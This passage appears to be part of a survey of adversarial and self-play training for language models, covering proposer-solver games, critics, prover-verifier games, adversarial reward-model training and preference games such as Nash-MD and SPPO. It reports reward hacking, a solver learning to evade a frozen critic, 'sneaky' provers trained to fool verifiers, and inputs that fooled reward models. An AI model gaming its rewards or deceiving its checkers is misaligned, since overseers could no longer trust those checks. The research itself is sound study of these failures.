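| MATH500 | 73.4% → 78.2% | 65.8% → 71.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.6% → 19.7% | 10.0% → 10.0% |
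| AMC 2023 | 42.4% → 61.6% | 50.0% → 45.0% |
| Minerva Math | 29.4% → 42.6% | 24.3% → 42.3% |
| GPQA | 30.6% → 40.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2% → 58.5% | 47.2% → 53.9% |
| Average of all eight | 34.0% → 44.5% | 33.1% → 37.5% |

The average gain was 4.4 points instead of 10.5. The results on the two competition tests, AIME and AMC, are partly noise. AIME has 30 problems and this AMC set has 40. The rerun's scores appear to come from one attempt per problem, so the drop on AMC amounts to two problems. Liu and colleagues averaged scores over 32 attempts on these tests. The smaller gains on the larger tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, are harder to explain by chance.

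Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning cannot distinguish reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that work only in one game. Their own method has GPT-4 read the games and changes the credit to

A_new = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

Here φ, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it develops from turn to turn. A player who wins by a rule of thumb such as "kings usually win" gets little reward for winning. Both players can earn a positive ψ in the same game, so the rewards are no longer zero-sum.

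This raised the average on the eight benchmarks to 43.3%, 5.8 points above the rerun of SPIRAL, so GPT-4's assessments added more than the games alone had. But the model was now learning from a much stronger model's judgments of its reasoning as well as from play. Training on GPT-4's scores without any reward for winning would help show whether the opponent still contributed.

### Why a proposer should not earn reward for every failure

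The adversary can write problems for the solver instead of playing a fixed game against it. Researchers call this adversary a proposer or challenger, and it is often the same model as the solver with different instructions. Let p be the share of attempts at a problem that the solver gets right. If the solver's reward is p and the proposer's is 1 − p, the rewards always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant.

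In a zero-sum game, the proposer gets the most reward from problems that nobody can solve, like the minimax adversary that builds impossible mazes. These problems don't have to be hard. The solver has no way to work out the answer to "How old is my neighbour?", and if a question has a wrong answer key, a correct answer is marked wrong. Such questions are also much easier to write than good problems.

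The solver learns nothing from them either, because GRPO and similar algorithms give no credit when all attempts at a problem earn the same reward. With four independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

When a solver is trained by comparing its attempts at the same problem, it learns from that problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail. With four independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p, the chance of this is 88% for p = 0.5, 34% for p = 0.1 and 4% for p = 0.01. A proposer that makes its problems too hard therefore leaves the solver with almost nothing to learn from.

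One remedy is to reward the proposer with p(1 − p), the score that Rutherford and colleagues used to choose mazes.

| Problem | p | Reward 1 − p | Reward p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| too easy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| within reach | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| very hard | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula is also related to how fast the solver can learn. Suppose the solver's chance of success, p, depends on a single number z through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of p with respect to z is then p(1 − p), so a small increase in z improves performance most when p is 1/2.

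With this reward, the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two payoffs add up to 2p − p², which rises from 0 to 1 as the solver improves. Both players gain as p rises to 0.5, and their interests conflict only above that point. The minimax theorem no longer applies, so the solver is not guaranteed a minimum score against every allowed proposer, but it gets problems of a suitable difficulty.

But a problem can have a suitable success rate without being sensible. If the problem is to guess the result of a hidden coin toss, the solver will be right half the time, so the proposer gets the maximum reward even though the solver learns nothing. These methods therefore also need a way to check that a problem is valid.

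### Quality scores in Language Self-Play

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a zero-sum game in which Llama 3.2 3B Instruct plays both sides. As the challenger, it writes several instructions, and as the solver, it answers each one several times. A reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores the answers. If V(q) is the average score for instruction q, an answer with score R gets the credit R − V(q), and the instruction gets V̄ − V(q), where V̄ is the average over all instructions in the batch. The challenger therefore gains by writing instructions that lead to poor answers.

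A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages the challenger from writing meaningless strings but does not prevent impossible requests. In one published example, after 1,000 training steps, the challenger asked for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres on the air from a single 12-litre scuba tank. The solver warned that this might be impossible but supplied a design anyway. It put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the surface pressure, when the true figure is about 11 times.

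Some runs degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that made sense. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score, for which a frozen copy of the original model gives each exchange from 0 to 7 points, one for each criterion it meets, such as a clear instruction or a useful answer. Both players receive this score, so both are rewarded for sensible exchanges and the game is no longer zero-sum. Kuba and colleagues found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

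GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers against the original model's on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The original model wins, draws and loses equally often against itself, so the win rate to beat is about 33%.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the GRPO model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on an existing set of instructions | 40.9% | – |
| zero-sum self-play | 40.1% | 40.0% |
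| self-play with quality scores | 40.6% | 43.1% |

The GRPO run used instructions from Alpaca, a collection generated by GPT-3 that Cheng and colleagues also used for their instruction examples. Self-play from the original model nearly matched the GRPO run without using any existing instructions. Self-play still depends indirectly on human data, through the reward model.

When self-play followed GRPO, the zero-sum version made the model slightly worse and the version with quality scores made it better. Most of that improvement came from Vicuna, a set of open-ended questions that makes up 80 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The win rate on Vicuna rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, or 14 more wins, compared with a net gain of about 18 on the whole test. Performance fell on Koala, which contains typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues suspect that the challenger's orderly style of writing left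 the solver less prepared for such requests.

### Majority votes and unit tests

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give the proposer only a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. The solver answers each problem four times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 if all four are the same or all four are different. Like p(1 − p), this reward is highest for problems of medium difficulty, but it is the same for every problem in that range.

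Most of the solver's attempts can agree on a wrong answer, and training will then reinforce the mistake. In one published example, the solver had to compute 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.69. It rounded the result of the division down to 3 and answered 235.

For programming problems, the proposer writes five unit tests, each a sample input with its expected output. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes, and the proposer's reward is 1 if the program passes some but not all of them. This rule can reward the proposer's own errors. If one of the five expected outputs is wrong, a correct program passes only four tests and the proposer receives its full reward.

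The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on multiplication and linear equations, and for its coding version on problems from the Codeforces website. It also includes two comparison runs. In one, the model could learn only from answer format, and in the other, only from a proposer that never changes.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
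| reward for answer format only | 82.6% | 55.3% | – |
| frozen proposer | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| proposer updated every 5 steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

On linear equations, learning the right answer format accounts for 11 of the 16 points gained. The frozen proposer produced 91% of the full improvement on multiplication, 77% on linear equations and 32% on programming, so most of the gain on the two mathematics tasks did not require training the proposer. Similarly, AdvGame's fixed adversary produced most of its safety gains.

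The advantage of a learning proposer also depended on how often it was updated. Updating it every 10 steps gave lower accuracy than freezing it on both linear equations and programming, as did updating it every step on linear equations. Chen and colleagues report the best test accuracy each run reached within 100 steps, averaged over three runs, which biases comparisons with the untrained model in favor of all the trained ones.

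*Search Self-play* (2025) trains models to answer questions by searching, and checks that the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer each proposed question. This check uses text from outside the solver, whereas a majority vote only measures whether the solver's answers agree with each other. The check can reject unanswerable questions, but it cannot correct errors in the documents.

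### Filtering problems before the solver sees them

A proposer's reward affects only the problems it writes later. If 30% of its current problems are invalid, the solver will still train on them, even if the proposer gets no reward for them. A filter removes them before they can harm the solver's training.

If all four answers to a problem differ, the proposer earns 0. But if the program running the majority vote still picks one of the four as the "majority", that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so GRPO reinforces an arbitrary answer and discourages the other three. Discarding the problem would prevent this update, but lowering the proposer's reward does not.

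*Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that whether self-play collapses depends more on filtering than on reward design, and that giving the proposer access to true answers can speed up collapse. True answers should prevent the solver from learning its own mistakes, but they do not make the problems varied or suitably difficult. The proposer can keep writing the same kind of problem with a correct answer each time.

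A model told to write varied problems may still write similar ones. Chen and colleagues had their proposer write 6,400 arithmetic problems before training, 16 at a time, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. These problems were less diverse than those it wrote one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them. A filter that checks each problem separately would not detect the lack of diversity, since every problem in a repetitive set can be valid. It would also have to compare problems with one another.

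## What if the adversary is a critic or a rival answer?

A critic reads the solver's finished answer and looks for a mistake in it, whereas a proposer acts before the solver has written anything. Using a critic suits tasks such as writing a biography or a program, where an answer must meet many requirements and checking all of them takes a lot of work.

### A critic that names one mistake

*RLAC* (2025) trains language models against such a critic. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to prompt s meets requirement c, and 0 if it does not. The answer is correct only if every requirement holds, so its score is the product of these ones and zeros. Such a product equals its smallest factor, and the solver's objective becomes

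max_π E[ min_c R(s, a, c) ]

where the solver's policy π writes a. Finding the minimum would still mean checking every requirement. RLAC therefore lets a critic κ read the answer and choose one:

max_π min_κ E[ R(s, a, c) ]

The two objectives are equal because the critic can choose a violated requirement every time if there is one, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and one is wrong. Checking one claim at random finds the error 5% of the time, and checking all of them takes 20 checks, but a perfect critic needs only one check.

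An outside validator decides whether the critic is right, so the critic cannot win with false accusations. If the validator confirms the failure the critic alleged, the critic earns 1 and the solver 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. They always sum to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from that constant. Both players learn by DPO from pairs in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed. The solver learns from pairs of answers, and the critic from pairs of accusations.

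In the first test, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on biographies of 120 people and then wrote about 50 others. The validator, FactScore, checks facts against Wikipedia, and it also supplied the test results. The main comparisons for RLAC were with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact in every training answer, and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each answer without checking any facts. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies by the 8B model.

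| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

FactTune-FS used 5.7 times as many checks as RLAC here, and between 3.7 and 7.1 times as many across the four combinations of model and length. RLAC was only slightly more accurate, and its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts.

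The second test was programming, where nobody can list every case a program should handle. The critic proposes a test case that it predicts the program will fail. RLAC raised the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5 Coder 7B Instruct from 55.1 to 56.6. Reinforcement learning on the results of existing tests reached 55.9, and training with a reward model reached 55.3. RLAC ran 192,000 test cases, compared with 7.86 million for the method that used existing tests. Much of this difference comes from RLAC using 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000. RLAC ran about 96 test cases per problem, and the other method ran about 357.

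Two further runs on the 4B model show what the critic and the validator contribute. In one, the critic stayed frozen, and in the other, the validator gave random verdicts.

| Training of the 4B model | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

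The solver's share of correct facts was highest with the frozen critic, but partly because the solver had learned to say less. The solver also learned to evade this critic. Soon about 81% of the facts the frozen critic flagged as wrong were actually correct, compared with about 60% for the learning critic after 16 rounds. In the programming test, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The solver's own scores differed less. It solved 92.1% of the HumanEval benchmark with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

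In an extreme test, the solver trained on random verdicts, which contain no information, and ended up slightly worse than before training. The programming runs were a milder test. Their validator relied on a simulated solution and made some mistakes, but the solver still improved.

### A verifier that resists convincing mistakes

RLAC's validator stays fixed, whereas Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained the checker to resist solutions designed to fool it. Their verifier is a small language model that scores solutions to school mathematics problems. A larger model, the prover, writes the solutions in one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be wrong.

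Only the sneaky prover is adversarial. It gains when the verifier accepts a wrong solution, and the verifier loses. But the verifier and the helpful prover both gain when a correct solution gets a high score, so the game as a whole is not zero-sum.

Each round of training starts with a new verifier, which learns to rank correct solutions above wrong ones. It trains on solutions by the original model and by the opponents from all earlier rounds, as in fictitious play. A new prover then trains against the finished verifier. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V′ is positive, the prover's reward is V′ for a solution that fits its role and −V′ for one that does not. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. A sneaky prover therefore loses reward when it writes a convincing but correct solution.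 Both stages require problems with known answers.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less reliable at judging whether they were correct. The helpful prover from the game also became more accurate, and its solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's. It remained less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

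To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. These provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. The researchers tried three reward rules. Except in the first round, no prover trained under any of them fooled a verifier with a hundredth of its pretraining compute within 8,000 steps. Under two of the rules, provers could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of their compute until round 4.

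Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, because the verifier was too weak. When the two were equally large, the verifier stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Over the rounds, the contractors became worse at recognising the sneaky prover's errors, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

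### Reward models trained against their own errors

When a solver trains on the scores of a reward model, it drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) look for such answers in advance and train the reward model on them. In this game, the reward model is the solver, and the adversary is a language model that writes bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

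The adversary needs a way to recognise a bad answer without asking a person, so the method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model. Let R₁ be the score from the model under attack, R₂ the score from the second model, and T the average R₁ of ordinary answers to the same prompt. If R₁ is above T, the adversary earns

R₁ − λ·R₂

with λ between 8 and 12. Otherwise it earns much less. It therefore looks for answers that the first model considers better than average and the second considers terrible. This payoff is only a substitute for the reward model's true error, so the game is not exactly zero-sum.

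Human annotators judged 50 pairs of answers for each of three leading reward models. The attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the answer the annotators thought was worse. It succeeded 100% of the time against a 27B Skywork model, 83% against a 70B Nemotron model and 79% against a 340B Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. When Llama 405B replaced the human annotators, it counted only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model as successful, so the attacks may have fooled Llama too.

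Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data of an 8B reward model. Each pair ranks an ordinary answer above an adversarial one. They retrained the model from scratch, attacked it with a new adversary, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

The benefit was mainly stability. Solvers trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one, but their best performance was only slightly higher. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the pairs. Their method also cannot find answers that both reward models overrate. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) presents another way to find a reward model's failures, searching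 for good answers with low scores as well as bad answers with high ones.

### Preferences as the payoff

In a preference game, the opponent is a rival policy that answers the same prompt, and each policy wins with the probability that a judge prefers its answer. The opponent can win by writing a better-liked answer, without searching for failures in the other one. If both answers contain the same factual error, neither loses because of it, so neither policy has an incentive to look for it.

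Let P(y, y′) be the probability that the judge prefers answer y to answer y′. Since P(y, y′) + P(y′, y) = 1, the game becomes zero-sum if we subtract 1/2 from each payoff. The game is symmetric because both players choose from the same answers under the same rules. Each player can therefore guarantee whatever the other can, which means the value is 0. So an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every answer.

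The usual reward model cannot represent every judge. Like DPO, it gives each answer a score r and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it rules out preferences that form a ring. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) show how a population can have such preferences. One group of people always prefers answer B to A, a second prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each group is otherwise indifferent. If the groups are equally large, a randomly chosen person prefers B to A with probability (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3. The other two pairs work out the same way:

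| Answer | wins against A | wins against B | wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose answer B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each in two-thirds of comparisons. No reward can reproduce these preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(B) > r(A), r(C) > r(B) and r(A) > r(C). But a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 of its comparisons with any of them.

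If the first group makes up 30% of the population and the other two 35% each, people prefer B to A 65% of the time, and they prefer A to C and C to B 67.5% of the time. A has the best average record, so a reward model gives it the highest score. A solver that maximises this score always answers A, and so loses to B 65% of the time. The equilibrium policy answers A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%, and again wins half its comparisons against each answer. If the first group were instead slightly larger than a third, the reward-maximising solver would always answer B, while the equilibrium would change only a little.

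According to *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers have observed cycles in real human preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Munos and colleagues note that psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have such cycles, but that a group can have one even if each member's preferences are consistent.

A reward can mislead even without a ring if the solver cannot always give the best answer. Suppose one policy's answers always score 0, while another's score 10 in 40% of cases and −2 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average score, 2.8, but wins only about 47% of comparisons with the first.

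### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads two answers together and estimates P. They then look for an equilibrium of a game that penalises each player, with strength τ, for moving away from the starting model μ. This game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, the kind that magnetic mirror descent finds.

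Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first blends the current policy with the starting model to create an opponent, and then raises the probability of answers that do well against it:

opponent(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ opponent(y) · exp( η · P(y, opponent) )

Here η is the step size, and P(y, opponent) is the probability that y beats an answer drawn from the opponent. If η shrinks at a suitable rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the last policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. For τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. However, the proof requires a separate probability for every possible answer, which no language model stores.

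For language models, Munos and colleagues use a policy gradient with P(y, y′) − 1/2 as the reward, minus the penalty. The opponent that writes y′ is again a blend of the two models, with weight β on the starting model. They tested the method on summarising text and used the language model PaLM 2 Large to compare the summaries. One of the models compared was trained by the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximises a reward model's score.

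| Opponent during training | Preferred to the starting model | Preferred to the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| starting model only (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| mostly the starting model (β = 0.75) | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| mostly the current model (β = 0.125) | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| current model only (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |

Training against the starting model alone worked worst, probably because a model that already wins almost every comparison has little left to learn from them. The best policy used a small share of the starting model.

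*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still cites the 59.8% figure as a win over RLHF. Munos and colleagues did not intend it to show that their method is superior. The two methods learned from different judges, a preference model and a reward model, and one judge may have been better. Munos and colleagues had also tuned the settings only lightly. The experiment does not test the argument about rings either, because the model with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others in the comparison. The equilibrium among these models is therefore to use that one every time.

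### Self-play preference optimisation

In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) start from multiplicative weights, without a blended opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · P(y, π_t) )

To approximate this step, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, and a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters compares them. If an answer's estimated win rate is w, training adjusts the new policy π to reduce

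( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η·(w − 1/2) )²

SPPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, sets a separate target for each answer. With η = 1, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons should become e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between a winning and a losing answer, so training can lower the loss by making the loser less likely without making the winner more likely.

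Their theorem covers the average of all the policies, which comes within order 1/√T of equilibrium if training can carry out each step exactly. It does not cover the last policy, and the example with three equal groups shows why. Let u be the uniform mixture of A, B and C. Each exact step changes the divergence KL(u, π_t) by

log Σ_y π_t(y) · exp( η · P(y, π_t) ) − η/2

A policy wins half its comparisons with itself, so the average of η·P(y, π_t) is η/2. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the average of exp(η·P(y, π_t)) is at least η/2, so the change is never negative. The current policy therefore never moves closer to the equilibrium by this measure, and it moves further away unless all the answers it still uses have equal win rates.

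*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) addresses this problem by applying extragradient steps to the preference game. *S-SPPO* (2026) instead changes the loss to account for how similar two answers are in meaning, because the original method does not calibrate the margin between winner and loser in this way.

### Do preference games beat reward-based training?

Wu and colleagues report that on AlpacaEval 2.0, SPPO raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by more than 11 points for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 38.8%. SPPO also outperformed repeated rounds of DPO on several benchmarks.

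Results from other papers make its advantage less clear. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites 44.7% for the same Llama model trained with SimPO, a game-free relative of DPO that assumes each answer has a single score. It also cites 42.6% for INPO, another preference-game method, trained from a different version of Llama 3 8B. The methods used different training data and judges, so these figures do not rank them reliably.

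Tsai and colleagues tested Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which is meant to raise an answer's win rate against the model's own answers. In the practical version, the model writes five answers to each prompt and GPT-4o writes a sixth. GPT-4o rates all six from 0 to 6, and the model trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings clearly differ. Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, while DPO on a fixed dataset raised it to 37.0%. Mistral 7B Instruct's win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4% with DNO and to 7.1% with DPO.

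These gains may not come from the game. In separate runs on Llama, removing GPT-4o's answers or the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. GPT-4o also judged the final test, and judges tend to favour models trained on their own output. The average length of Mistral's answers grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters, which the length correction may not fully offset. And because GPT-4o gives each answer a single number, its ratings of the six answers cannot be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Preference games have their clearest theoretical advantage when preferences are circular.

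The study also included SPPO and an online form of DPO, both of which ended slightly below the original Llama model. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because they tried only two learning rates. They trained each configuration once and did not run reinforcement learning against a reward model, so their results do not show whether a preference game beats RLHF.
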